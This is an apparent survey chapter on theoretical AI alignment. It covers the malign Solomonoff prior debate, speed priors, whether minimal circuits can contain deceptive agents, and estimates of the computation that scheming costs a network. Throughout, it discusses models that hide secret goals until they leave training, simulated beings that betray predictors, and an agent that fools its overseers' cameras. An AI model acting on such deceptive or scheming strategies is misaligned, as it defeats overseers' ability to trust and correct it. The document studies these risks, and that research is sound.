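The logarithmic factor is modest, but each token takes a lot of computation. Suppose a program executes 10¹² simple instructions. Its addresses and values need about w = 40 bits, since 2⁴⁰ is about 10¹². By the lower bound, each instruction needs tens of tokens. In the log-keeping construction, an instruction that writes K values takes 2Kw + 3K + 1 tokens. An instruction that writes one result and one new program position has K = 2, so it takes 167 tokens. A multiplication that takes 40 smaller steps, each writing three values, would need about 10,000 tokens.

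A language model with 100 billion active parameters (the weights it uses for every token) performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, because it multiplies by each weight once and adds the result. At 167 tokens per instruction, one simple instruction takes about 3.3 × 10¹³ operations. The whole trillion-instruction program takes about 3.3 × 10²⁵, which would occupy a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second for just over a year. A laptop that executes a billion instructions a second would finish the program in about 17 minutes. Going through a Turing machine could take up to 10²⁴ tokens, which would occupy the faster computer for more than six billion years. These estimates leave out the work of looking back over earlier text, which would be about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ tokens long even at 167 tokens per instruction.

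Almost none of this overhead applies to an agent whose behaviour is stored in the weights. If training has produced a network that maps situations directly to actions, choosing an action that fits in one token takes one forward pass, or 2 × 10¹¹ operations. That is less than a hundredth of what the log-keeping construction needs for a single instruction. When such an agent reasons in a chain of thought, each token is a step of its own reasoning, and the network does not have to interpret a second program. Writing as an agent with goals takes no more computation per token than writing other text.

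The construction by Li and colleagues also stores its program in the weights, so its overhead comes from writing out exact memory contents bit by bit. To run an arbitrary program supplied as text, the stored program would have to be an interpreter, which would slow it further. An agent that makes approximate judgments can avoid most of both slowdowns, but any calculation too long for one forward pass still has to continue in its chain of thought.

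## Weighing programs by length and speed: when simulated agents win

Running time affects which programs an optimizer selects only if the selection rule takes it into account. The Solomonoff prior, a theoretical ideal of prediction, gives a program of l bits a weight of 2⁻ˡ, however long it runs. To predict the next bit in a stream of data, one keeps every program that has reproduced the data so far, then compares the total weight of those that print a 1 next with the total weight of those that print a 0. No computer can do this exactly. In 2016 Christiano argued that even the exact version might go wrong, because agents inside some of the programs could control the predictions.

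### Universes inside short programs

Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains the argument using programs that predict what a person will type. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and reads off the typing. It may need fewer bits than the first because the universe began in a simpler state than the room is in now. A third simulates a different universe, where intelligent beings have evolved who have their own reasons to work out what the person will type.

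These beings might realize that their universe is simple enough to carry weight in the Solomonoff prior, and that somebody elsewhere may be using the prior to make important decisions. They could then control some easily located feature of their universe, such as the state of one particular spot at regular intervals, to match the data that person has seen. Their universe would become one of the programs that fit the data. At a critical moment, they could switch to false data chosen to make the person act as they want.

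Xu compares this to an invented programming language in which programmers must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program is to put ordinary Python code in quotation marks and run it. Any safety features of the invented language would be useless, because the main computation happens in Python. Similarly, the shortest program that fits some data may work by simulating a universe full of agents.

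Such a universe may take very few bits to specify. Xu's estimate starts from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off under simple rules. The rules take about 4 bytes in a suitable language. Xu guesses that a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life would take 8 bytes (one bit for each cell in an 8-by-8 square) and that a rule for reading the output would take 2. Xu puts the total at about 16 bytes and considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable. The data available before an important decision would contain at least a million bytes. A program that reproduces the data therefore has plenty of room for a universe, but this doesn't show that the beings win, because honest programs must account for the same data.

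Christiano's argument depends on how many bits it takes to specify where the data are. Suppose the laws of physics take the same number of bits in both programs. The direct program must also specify the source of the data, such as one camera on Earth. Christiano chose arbitrary figures of 1,000 bits for this and 600 bits for specifying the highest-energy events in a universe, which advanced beings could control. If there is only a 1% chance that they take up the project, that adds 7 bits, and if they pick their target at random from a trillion important streams of data, that adds another 40. The total is 647 bits, so the program containing the beings would outweigh the direct one by a factor of 2³⁵³.

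These figures are only illustrations, but they show where the advantage could come from. A camera takes many bits to specify because it is an arbitrary object, while beings who want their message read can put it somewhere that takes few bits to specify. They can also concentrate on users whose programming language happens to give the beings' universe a short description. Xu guesses that between one user in a million and one in a billion has such a language, which would add another 20 to 30 bits to the beings' advantage.

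### Cohen's objections

Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, debated the argument with Christiano at length. Cohen first objected that the beings cannot see how their universe's program produces its output. They might work out their laws of physics perfectly and still not know whether the program reads its output from high-energy events, a certain location or something else. So sensible agents would not devote many resources to a guess they can never check.

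Christiano replied that the beings don't need to know. They can ignore any output rule they can't influence, then use the most probable of the rest, or several at once. They win if their best option is more probable than a rule that happens to read one particular camera. Cohen conceded that the beings would not be completely ignorant, since simpler output rules are more likely, but still thought this would give them very little control.

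Cohen's second objection is stronger. If the beings choose their target from a list of important data streams, a program could choose from the same list without simulating any beings. Cohen put rough numbers on each part of the beings' program:

| What the program must specify | Cohen's estimate |
|---|---|
| Reasoning beings emerge | 18 bits |
| They emerge before the output starts | 18 bits |
| They guess well which output they can control | 40 bits |
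| They decide to reproduce important data | 15 bits |
| They decide to betray the user | 5 bits |
| **Total** | **96 bits** |
| A program that picks important data directly | 30 bits |

On these estimates, the direct program has about 2⁶⁶ times the weight, which would leave the beings with almost no influence. Cohen was very unsure of some of the numbers and gave a range of 18 to 150 bits for the third.

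Christiano answered that the direct program must scan many possible worlds for important predictions, and that a program with beings in it could likewise scan many worlds for a pattern that only a civilization would produce. That scan would replace the first three rows. The comparison then depends on whether such a pattern takes fewer bits to define than "an important prediction". On Cohen's figures, the beings' two decisions take 20 of the 30 bits, so the scan would have to take fewer than 10 for the beings to win.

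Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, restate the second objection for AI systems that learn to imitate humans. They argue that "this data comes from some important and exploitable world" is a simpler explanation than "intelligent beings are copying data from some important and exploitable world". Both explanations must then specify which world it is and where in it the data come from, so the difficulty of pointing to a camera doesn't favor the second. They add that the beings would have to go ahead despite the resources required and despite never finding out whether the plan worked. They also argue that if the second explanation were simpler, people ought to believe that a demon is feeding them their experiences. They note that Christiano considers the argument only possibly correct for the advanced AI systems that people will actually build.

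Their reply depends on how many bits it takes to define "important and exploitable" in a programming language. The beings don't need a definition, because they can recognize an important decision by thinking about it. But the program must contain enough to produce beings who think about such things, and nobody has measured how many bits that takes or how many the definition takes.

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, moved partly towards Christiano's view. The Solomonoff prior includes no assumption that the predictor is part of the world it predicts. Anyone who builds a predictor knows that its data come from a machine on an inhabited planet, but under the prior the data could as easily come from the inside of a star. A hypothesis about beings who care only about decision makers rules out most such locations, so it needs far fewer extra bits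 to specify where the data come from. Wyeth nevertheless lists many conditions that the beings' universe must meet. It has to be simple, and intelligence has to evolve there fairly early, since pointing to a very late time can take many bits. The beings must also have enough computing power for their simulations and care a great deal about other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign "in practice".

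### Making time cost something

Simulating a universe until life evolves takes an enormous number of steps, so a penalty on steps might remove the problem. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed a prior with such a penalty. His earlier *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) defines it with a coin:

1. Toss the coin until it comes up heads. If that takes i tosses, the time budget is 2ⁱ steps.
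2. Run a universal machine. Whenever it asks for another bit of its program, toss the coin to choose the bit and halve the budget.
3. Stop when the number of steps exceeds the budget.

Each bit of a program halves its budget, so an l-bit program that needs t steps finishes only if the number of tosses, i, is at least l + log₂ t. The chance of that many tosses is about 2⁻ˡ/t. The chance that the tosses also produce that program is another 2⁻ˡ, so the program's weight is about 2⁻²ˡ/t. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) proved this formula up to a constant factor in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* and studied a variant with weight 2⁻ˡ/t.

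One formula covers the whole family. Let the cost of a program be

l + c log₂ t,

where c is the number of bits that each doubling of the running time costs. The Solomonoff prior has c = 0. The variant has c = 1, the same exchange rate as Levin search. Schmidhuber's original version ranks programs as if c were ½, because 2l + log₂ t is just twice l + ½ log₂ t.

Filan and colleagues proved that, in their variant, the total weight of all data that no program can produce within t steps is at most 1/t. They also showed that when a reasonably fast deterministic program generates a sequence, the number of prediction errors grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length. Calculating the predictions exactly is still impractical, and the general upper bound on the time it takes is doubly exponential.

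The runtime penalty is mild for most purposes. At c = 1, a program that runs 2¹⁰⁰ times longer is penalized by only 100 extra bits. In the warehouse example, the brute-force program is 500 bits shorter but takes about 15 more doublings of runtime, so the penalty would have to exceed 33 bits per doubling for the faster program to score better.

In Christiano's illustration, the beings' advantage of 353 bits disappears at c = 1 if their program takes more than 2³⁵³ times as many steps as the direct one. But a direct program that simulates the whole universe is also very slow, so the penalty affects both. Fast approximations that don't simulate a universe at all benefit most from the penalty.

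### When an inner search costs less than an answer

A time penalty can also make it worthwhile to hand the work to an inner search. Christiano considered a search for a program with some property that is short to state and quick to check, such as the ability to cut a huge network into two parts with few links between them. Suppose the best such program has l bits and runs for 2ᵀ steps. Written out directly, it costs

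l + cT.

The alternative is a program that contains only the property and instructions to try everything. Suppose this takes s bits. There are about 2ˡ programs of length l, and testing each takes up to 2ᵀ steps, so the inner search takes about 2ˡ⁺ᵀ steps and costs

s + c(l + T).

The inner search has the lower total penalty when s < (1 − c)l. The program's own running time cancels because it adds cT to both penalties.

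At c = 0, any search shorter than the answer wins. At c = 1, a brute-force search never wins, because each bit it saves in length doubles the time it needs. Christiano therefore called the speed prior the "least you can reasonably care about speed". With a weaker penalty, the selected program will often be a search that applies a stronger penalty.

In Christiano's example, l = 1,000, T = 2,000 and c = ½. The program counts as 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 bits when written out. The inner search takes 2³⁰⁰⁰ steps and counts as 1,500 + s bits, so it wins if s, the combined length of its code and the property, is less than 500 bits.

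A more efficient search might need only 2ᵃˡ trials, with a below 1. Its total is then s + c(al + T), and it wins when s < (1 − ca)l. The table gives the break-even value of s for each search against a 1,000-bit program.

| Cost of each doubling | Brute force (a = 1) | Better search (a = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| c = ½ | 500 bits | 750 bits |
| c = 1 | never wins | 500 bits |
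| c = 2 | never wins | never wins |

Christiano's second example is a local search that improves a candidate by small changes and can fill in a 1,000-bit program in 2⁵⁰⁰ steps. He gave its cost under the speed prior as 500 bits, which leaves out the time the finished program takes to run. If each of 2⁵⁰⁰ trials runs a candidate for 2²⁰⁰⁰ steps, the search costs 2,500 + s bits, against 3,000 for the program written out. If the search can build the program without running any candidates, the total time is barely more than 2²⁰⁰⁰ steps, so the cost is about 2,000 + s bits. The search costs less in both cases if s is small, so Christiano's conclusion still holds. To prevent delegation altogether, c has to be at least 1/a, and nobody knows how small a is for the best possible search.

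*getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* describes a related difficulty with using a steep speed penalty against deception. A deceptive model has to work out what its training rewards as well as pursue its own goal, and a steep penalty might prevent the extra computation this takes. But if the tasks are varied enough, the same penalty may favour a fast program that learns each task as it comes. Such a program tends to choose the simplest solution it can find, which brings back the preference for simplicity and the risk that comes with it.

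The derivation applies only when the property takes fewer bits to state than the program. Christiano pointed out that in ordinary machine learning, the model is traditionally simpler than the data it has to fit. An inner search that had to store all the data would be longer than the model it was searching for. A short property is more plausible when designers add a general requirement, such as consistency between a model's answers.

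An inner search of this kind need not have any goal beyond the stated property. But if the check for that property is only approximate, a powerful inner search may find a program that passes it without doing what the designers wanted. To avoid this, Christiano preferred to have the outer optimizer consider the hypothesis "some program with this property runs within a certain time" and do the search itself, where designers can see it.

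### The simulated scientist

Christiano and the computer scientist Wei Dai applied similar reasoning to prediction in another debate, about Cohen's design for a safe agent. The design penalized computation to exclude programs that simulate whole civilizations. Dai and Christiano doubted that the penalty would be enough, because good fast predictions of the physical world require many approximations and rules of thumb. Suppose the laws of physics take n bits to specify and a good set of approximations takes N bits, with N much larger than n. A program that lists the approximations needs about N bits, while a program that simulates a scientist needs only n bits for the physics and a fixed number for the scientist, who can work out the approximations.

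Suppose, with invented figures, that the physics takes 1,000 bits, the scientist 500 and the list of approximations 10,000. The list runs in 2²⁰ steps and the scientist in 2¹⁰⁰. At c = 1, the list totals 10,020 bits, while the scientist and the physics together total 1,600. The list has the lower total only when each doubling of the number of steps adds more than about 106 bits.

Cohen did not dispute that a program could save bits by doing science, but questioned whether the science had to come with an agent. A program that only does science should be shorter than one that does science and then betrays its user, so it should have more weight. Xu answers a similar objection by pointing out that the program doesn't have to specify the betrayal. A simulated being with its own goals will predict well as long as that serves them, and can decide on its own to betray the user.

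That answer works only if the shortest scientist has goals. Cohen suggested a program that describes the exact physics, then searches for a much faster approximation. Christiano replied that a brute-force search would be far too slow to receive any weight, and asked for a procedure that was not slower or longer than every goal-directed reasoner. Cohen had no complete algorithm, but observed that many powerful algorithms people use have short descriptions, and thought that a powerful heuristic search could be one of them.

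Christiano and Dai are right only if good approximations take far more bits to list than to derive, the speed penalty is low enough to leave time for deriving them, and goal-directed reasoners are among the highest-weighted programs that can do so. Cohen needs either a search procedure without goals that has more weight than any such reasoner, or a very steep speed penalty. Small differences in program length would decide which view is right. In the invented example, a goal-free procedure as fast as the 500-bit scientist would have 2⁵⁰ times the scientist's weight if it were 450 bits long, and 1/2⁵⁰ of that weight if it were 550 bits long.

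Gradient descent is some evidence for Cohen's view, because it takes very few bits to describe, does no planning, and finds excellent approximations. But the networks it produces might themselves contain agents, which weakens this evidence. Christiano thought the only good arguments for safety applied when the prior ignored length and penalized only computation. Such a prior would exclude all reasoning that a stored answer could replace. A penalty on circuit size might come close to such a prior, but Christiano considered its effect an open question.

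### Priors with a limit on computation

Neither scheme quite describes trained networks. Among programs that fit into a forward pass, faster ones have no obvious advantage, and the network can't run a program that doesn't fit. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, uses "bounded simplicity prior" for a prior that favours short descriptions and also limits computation, either by excluding slow programs or by giving them less weight. Kosoy thinks transformers have roughly this kind of prior.

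In an online discussion of AI systems trained to imitate people, Kosoy argued that such a prior could favour an inner agent. An exact description of a human brain takes many bits. An agent that understands evolution and the wider world could infer some of the brain's features instead of storing them, so it would need fewer bits. Kosoy expected systems to reach this point before they could do any task that demands equally sophisticated reasoning, but could not say which task that would be.

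A critic replied that speed was the better guide to what a network would learn. Many simple methods, including gradient descent, can find good solutions with a lot of computation, but few can do so with little. If a network uses much less computation per run than its training did, it may not have enough to run a better learning method than the one that trained it.

Kosoy answered that an inner agent would probably add little to the computation needed to emulate a brain. Under the speed prior with c = 1, an agent that needed as much computation as the emulation itself would double the total and so add one bit to the penalty. An agent that needed a thousandth as much would add about a seven-hundredth of a bit. Only an extreme penalty could outweigh a real saving in program length, and Kosoy feared that such a penalty would make learning infeasible or harm performance on new cases. The critic,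 however, had suggested only that the limits of real networks already had a similar effect, not that anyone should add a penalty.

A hard limit does rule out the crudest inner searches. If testing one candidate takes a million operations, the 2 × 10¹¹ operations in a forward pass of the earlier example's language model allow at most 200,000 candidates. A brute-force search could cover all the programs of 17 bits, about two characters of text, but not all those of 18 bits. An inner search in a single pass would therefore need strong guidance about which programs to test. The limit gives no protection against an agent that the weights already describe, because no search is needed to find it.

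*Proof idea* (2025) sketches a possible proof that ideal Bayesian learning with a transformer is equivalent to Solomonoff induction over programs with limited computation. Such a predictor would do about as well as any other prediction method within the same limit. The sketch is early and does not cover gradient descent.

Even a complete proof might not exclude hostile agents. In the discussion below Wyeth's post, one participant favoured a version of Solomonoff induction with fixed limits on program length and running time. If some honest program of K bits predicts well within those limits, the combined predictor's total excess error is at most about K bits. Another participant objected that this bound doesn't restrict when the errors occur. With K = 1,000, the predictor could give the truth only a 50% chance on a thousand occasions when the honest program was certain of it. An inner agent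 could predict perfectly for years and save its errors for the decisions it cared about. The objector offered perhaps $400 for an explanation of how the bound could rule this out.

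## Whether the smallest circuit for a task can contain an agent

If an optimizer ignored description length and penalized only computation, an agent that used any computation on its own plans would seem to be at a disadvantage. Christiano asked in *Open question* whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. A Boolean circuit is a fixed network of logic gates without loops, in which each gate combines two bits into one. A calculation that repeats a step a thousand times needs a thousand copies of that step's gates, so the number of gates measures the total work.

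Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task cannot contain an agent. Suppose the smallest circuit that forecasts electricity demand to some accuracy contained the reasoner from the earlier example, which works out on every run that it should forecast well. Someone could replace the gates that work this out with a constant "yes". The new circuit would have no way to reach a different conclusion next winter. It would make the same forecasts with fewer gates, so the original circuit was not the smallest.

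A related argument is that only part of an agent's circuit does the useful work, and that part is itself a smaller circuit. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, explored this idea in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*. In Taylor's example, an agent wants to send a rocket to Neptune and simulates an alien civilization to ask for a design. The aliens' rocket works, but it also serves their own ends. Taylor found it odd that thinking about how aliens think about rockets could work better than thinking about rockets directly.

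In Taylor's toy model, a rocket works only if a scrambling function turns its design into a string that begins with 100 zeros. Finding such a design blindly would take about 2¹⁰⁰ guesses. The agent simulates an engineer who knows two working designs, one honest and one treacherous, and who passes on the treacherous one. The agent can check that it works and has nothing better, so it accepts. The treachery succeeds only because the agent can't read the honest design, which is already somewhere in its own computation because it is running the engineer. Christiano considered circuits an easier case, because the smallest circuit uses that information in the best possible way. One reader of Taylor's post suspected that extracting the information might itself take a lot of computation, which would weaken the argument for circuits too.

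The natural way to prove Christiano's "no" is to find a recipe that turns any circuit containing a daemon into a smaller circuit that does the same job. Cryptography rules out an efficient recipe, because a programmer can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that no fast procedure can find the gates to replace with "yes". Scrambling adds gates, so a scrambled circuit is not the smallest, which gave Christiano a reason to believe the answer is "no" even without a proof. But a circuit can be just as tangled without anyone scrambling it, and the gates an agent uses for plotting may also help perform the task.

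### Tasks that call for an agent

A constant "yes" can replace only reasoning that always ends in "yes". One reader of Christiano's post proposed a counterexample in which the reasoning determines the answer. Someone trains a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games, and the smallest accurate circuit contains the opponent's reasoning. Because the example might seem unfair when the task itself asks for an adversary, the reader added that the later games differ from the training games and that the opponent knows this. During training, the opponent plays so that the best response to its strategy is also the one it can punish most severely later. A player who responds that way wins throughout training and then loses. To predict the opponent's moves, the circuit has to contain the search for such a strategy.

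The example works only if no smaller circuit predicts the same moves without searching for the trap. Another proposed counterexample fails because a smaller circuit can do the same task. Suppose a circuit must predict what a person will say after n steps of thought, for any n up to 100. It could chain 100 copies of a one-step simulator and select the output of the nth. Removing the selector makes the circuit smaller, but it then always reports the last output. Its predictions are still correct if the simulated person has resolved never to change an answer after the first step on any input that might occur in training. On other inputs, the person can use the remaining 99 steps to plot. But as someone pointed out in reply, a single one-step simulator would predict equally well with about a hundredth of the gates.

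Evolution suggests a different kind of exception. Humans want food and friends rather than calculating how to leave the most descendants. These goals take much less brainpower to pursue, and they usually led to descendants in the past. A small circuit for leaving descendants might work the same way, and it would keep pursuing food and friends where these no longer helped. Christiano accepted this point and said the argument for "no" plausibly applies only to agents that do the task as a means to something else. In the maze example, an agent that wants red objects never reasons about whether to reach the door, so it has no such reasoning to remove.

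### A learner inside the smallest circuit

In 2019 Evan Hubinger argued that even the first kind of agent, which does the task for ulterior reasons, can appear in a minimal circuit. The argument in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* concerns circuits that learn. Imagine a family of tasks of the form "classify this image, given these labelled examples", where the examples differ from task to task. People solve such tasks by training a model on the examples and then running it, and the smallest circuit might do the same. The argument then runs as follows:

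1. Take n tasks, and let M be the smallest circuit whose average score over all of them reaches some target.
2. Assume that M works by learning: it searches for a good policy for the task at hand, then runs that policy.
3. Assume that on at least one of the tasks, the policy M finds is deceptive.
4. Combine the tasks into one large task. At the start, chance picks one of the n tasks with equal probability, and everything afterwards follows that task's rules and rewards.
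5. Any circuit's expected score on the large task is (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ)/n, where Rᵢ is its score on task i. This is the same average as in step 1, so the smallest circuit that reaches the target is again M.
6. The large task includes every situation from the task in step 3, so M behaves deceptively somewhere in it.

The large task is therefore a single task whose minimal circuit is deceptive. The deception is in the policy that M finds. M as a whole has no hidden plan, and Hubinger describes it as doing its best to find and run a good policy.

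Steps 4 to 6 are routine. A commenter noticed that these steps use no property of deception, so one could replace "is deceptive" with any other description of behaviour. They don't use step 2 either. They show only that if the smallest circuit for a family of tasks misbehaves on one of them, then so does the smallest circuit for some single task. The converse is trivial, because a family can consist of one task. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general, and replied that the story about learning was there to make step 3 believable.

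Step 2 drew the strongest objection. People use machine learning because they can't write down a good image classifier directly, but the smallest circuit doesn't depend on what people can write. One critic therefore expected the circuit to contain the finished policies and a series of tests to choose the right one for each task. The argument that the circuit would leave out deception because it is wasted work should apply to learning as well.

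Hubinger answered that stored policies take more gates with every added task, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. Suppose, with invented figures, that a learner takes a billion gates and each stored policy takes a million. Storing the policies then takes fewer gates below 1,000 tasks, and learning takes fewer above that. If the policies share so much that each additional one needs only 10,000 gates, the threshold rises to about 100,000 tasks. Hubinger gave the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, where it is hard to imagine a table beating a method that moves downhill. The critic conceded that a plain table would fail on unlimited inputs, but still expected good rules of thumb to beat learning.

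Part of this disagreement came from treating small circuits and fast programs as the same thing. A program on an ordinary computer can read one entry of a huge table and ignore the rest, so if only running time counts, a table is almost always faster than learning. A circuit needs gates for every entry, even those the current input doesn't use. The smallest circuit may well store answers for common cases and use search for the rest, like chess programs that look up frequent endgames.

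Step 3 requires a family that includes at least one task hard enough for the learned policy to be a capable agent with its own goal. A learner that only produces small image classifiers gives no reason for concern. Christiano later called Hubinger's argument a "reasonably convincing negative answer" to the hope that minimal circuits are free of daemons.

### Why the penalty stops at the inner search

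Even if the smallest circuit for one task on its own never contained a daemon, that would not make the learned policy safe, because the fastest way to find a policy is not to look for the fastest policy. Suppose the inner search tests n candidates. Each takes m gates to generate, f to run on the examples and s to score, and the winner then takes w gates to run on the actual input. The total is

n(m + f + s) + w.

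If testing a candidate takes a million gates and the search tests 10,000, the tests take 10 billion gates. A winner of 500,000 gates accounts for 0.005% of the total. Testing one more candidate to find a winner half the size would take a million gates and save 250,000. The penalty favours candidates that take fewer gates to test on average, but within that limit the search stops at the first one that works. Hubinger expects this to be a simple program because simple programs are the easiest to reach. In this way, a speed penalty can bring back the preference for simplicity.

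In 2022 a researcher whom Hubinger mentored spent a summer looking for a penalty that an inner search would pass on to the programs it finds, and reported that almost nothing worked. One proposal would require each gate to send its output to only one place. Such a circuit can't share gates between subtasks, so each part has to be the smallest for its own subtask. But it also can't reuse intermediate results, which even a circuit that adds two numbers needs to do, and it would probably generalize very badly.

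Another proposal was to give the model a tool for testing candidates and count each test as very little computation, so that the winner would account for more of the total. The model might then formulate other computations as tests so that they also counted for less. If tests counted for little enough, generating candidates would make up most of the total, which again favours simple candidates. A third proposal had the model output the program it found, so that designers could penalize that program directly. But a model that has seen the input can work out the answer first and output a program that merely prints it. If the model hasn't seen the input, there is little reason for it to search for a program suited to that input.

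Christiano thought that people who evaluate a model's answers might be able to do what a fixed penalty could not. Suppose designers knew a safe search method that performed as well as unsafe ones. Evaluators who understood its advantages would have more confidence in a forecast from a model that used it internally, so training would reward the model for using it. Christiano called it "totally unclear" whether a speed penalty could work at every level in this way, but he did not think Hubinger's counterexample was a reason to give up on such penalties.

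### The work of deceiving

Yonadav Shavit (2022) defended speed penalties in *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* by comparing three programs. All three search for good actions, but they differ in what they store and what they have to compute each time.

| Program | Stores | Works out each time |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | a rule for finding the goal that training rewards | how to achieve that goal |
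| Deceptive, with a stored check | the same rule, a secret goal and a test for having left training | whether it has left training, then how to achieve the relevant goal |
| Deceptive, with only a simple goal | the simplest possible goal | that it must pass training, what training rewards, and how to achieve that |

The deceptive program with a stored check is both longer and slower than the honest one, so any mixture of penalties on length and running time disfavours it. For example, it might wait until it sees the factors of a famous large number that nobody can currently factor. The deceptive program with only a simple goal is shorter than the honest program but slower. Shavit guessed that storing a fact usually takes less computation than working it out again, which also involves considering several wrong answers, but he described this as a vague intuition.

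The result depends heavily on how one converts time into bits. Suppose, with invented figures, that the honest program is 500 bits longer and the deceptive one takes 0.1% more steps. Under the speed prior with c = 1, the deceptive program scores far better, because doubling the steps adds only one bit. A penalty on circuit size favors the honest one, because 0.1% of a billion-gate calculation is a million gates, while storing 500 bits takes at most about 500 gates. Shavit's argument therefore works much better for circuits than for the speed priors that computer scientists have studied most.

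One critic argued that a competent agent could identify what training rewards with almost no extra work, because it has to understand its surroundings anyway. Shavit replied that an honest program could use the same shortcut, with "do what the surroundings reward" as its goal. The critic came to agree that deception would still make a program longer or slower. Another critic doubted that gradient descent would ever produce a general search procedure with a replaceable goal. They described an agent trained to guard diamonds that discovers its overseers judge it only by camera images and learns to fool the cameras. Shavit accepted that the argument does not cover this agent, because it pursues what training rewards and has no secret goal.

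Hubinger raised three objections in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022). Any usable penalty includes some preference for short programs, so the time saved may not justify the extra length. A model with memory can work out once that it should do well in training, then look up that conclusion in very little time. And the model may run an inner search that doesn't apply the penalty. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, adds that a stored conclusion takes up space, as a stored goal does. Once "do well in training" is stored and produces good behaviour, training might keep it and delete the goal that led to it, much as in Christiano's original argument.

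### From minimal circuits to trained networks

Gradient descent does not compare all possible circuits, so it may not find the smallest one. A proof that minimal circuits are safe would therefore show only that a smaller and safer circuit exists, not that training would find it. Hubinger's argument is similarly limited because it does not establish how often training produces deceptive learners. It does show that penalizing size does not guarantee safety in general, even with a perfect optimizer. Christiano never thought the question important in itself, since nearly all realistic training also favours simplicity, for example by reusing weights.

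Developers would also have good reasons not to look for the smallest circuit. A strict size penalty removes everything that makes no difference in training, including parts the model would need later. Hubinger's example is a model of balls bouncing in a box. With 100 balls, a general model checks 4,950 pairs for collisions. If each ball meets only about six neighbours during training, a smaller circuit can check 300 pairs and score just as well, but it fails once the balls mix.

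Experiments provide evidence of a similar problem. As networks grow, their errors on new cases often fall, then rise to a peak near the size at which they can just fit their training data, then fall again. Choosing the smallest network that fits the data therefore tends to select one of the worst. A critic objected that these experiments vary the width of networks and not their depth, so they provide little evidence about penalties on serial steps. But circuit size depends on width too, so the objection doesn't apply to a penalty on size.

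Paul Colognese notes in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) that a fixed limit on computation, such as a forward pass, leaves an agent free to plot on easy inputs, where the task needs only part of the available computation. Colognese prefers to penalize average computation, for example by letting a network answer from an early layer and penalizing answers from later ones. A network that is already deceptive might evade the penalty by giving poor early answers to gain more time. Retaining memory between tasks would also weaken the penalty.

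In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith estimated how much work deception might take in a network with 1,000 layers and up to 10,000 serial steps. If the agent needs ten steps to decide to play along, and does nothing useful until it has finished, it loses about 0.1% of its computation. Storing a more complicated honest goal might take one million weights out of a trillion, or 0.0001%. Carlsmith concluded that the extra reasoning probably matters more than the saving in storage. The 0.1% falls to 0.001% if the scheming takes up only a hundredth of the network's width and the rest does useful work in the meantime. Carlsmith also counted the work of checking whether it is time to escape, which could be much harder when overseers set traps. He warned that random variation in training could outweigh all of these differences.

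Chain of thought gives a model more room for such reasoning. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) argues that the extra computation probably doesn't matter for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained to reason at length before answering. The post proposes an experiment in which such a model begins training with a short passage of scheming at the start of its chain of thought. It gives a 75% chance that a comparable amount of training, with a mild penalty on length, would fail to remove the passage. Removing a 50-token passage that precedes 10,000 tokens of other reasoning would shorten the text by only half a percent.

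## Whether gradient descent has reason to build an inner search

Gradient descent will build an inner search only if the search improves a network's answers more than other uses of the same weights and computation would, and only if the small steps toward it also help.

Hubinger and colleagues gave the best-known argument that a search could be worth building. A good policy for a complicated task may take many bits to write out, while a short program that searches for good actions can produce the same policy. Their example is a single long maze. If the route passes 10,000 junctions with two ways forward at each, a list of turns takes 10,000 bits. A program that can solve any maze might take about 2,000 bits, like the brute-force program in the warehouse, however long the route is. An optimizer biased toward short programs could therefore select a general maze-solver even if training used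 only one maze.

How much an inner search saves depends on regularities in the task. A few simple rules are enough for perfect tic-tac-toe, so a search would save nothing, and no program can compress random labels. A search saves much more in chess and Go, because positions vary enormously but the same method works in all of them.

### Splitting a fixed budget

Hubinger and colleagues also proposed a model that does not depend on a preference for short programs. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options, so picking the best of about a million options takes 20 bits. Training supplies P bits in total, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. There are N kinds of environment, and each needs a completely different policy. Training can spend f(x) bits on building a search that applies x bits of optimization to whatever environment the network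 is in. It divides the rest equally among the N environments, to tune the network's behaviour in each. The model assumes that training settles on the x that gives each environment the most optimization in total:

x* = argmax [(P − f(x))/N + x], with f(x) ≤ P.

"Argmax" means the value of x that makes the expression largest. A better search helps in every environment, while a bit used for tuning helps in only one.

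The model does not specify f. Suppose f(x) = 10x², so that each extra bit of search takes more training than the last, and the training budget P is 10,000 bits. Improving the search is then worthwhile until one more bit would take N bits of training, which happens at x = N/20. But x can't exceed about 31.6, where the search uses up the whole budget.

| Kinds of environment (N) | Bits from search (x*) | Bits from tuning, per environment | Total | Total without search |
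|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 999.75 | 1,000.25 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 400 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

The search adds almost nothing to the total with ten kinds of environment, but triples it with a thousand. In the latter case, training works best with no tuning.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, one of which is that nothing learned in one environment helps in another. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes current training on about a million environments, but a million programming tasks share languages, tools and habits. Tuning for one of them helps with many others, so N in the model's sense is far below a million. There is also no single correct way to count environments, because tasks may look alike at a high level but differ completely in their details.

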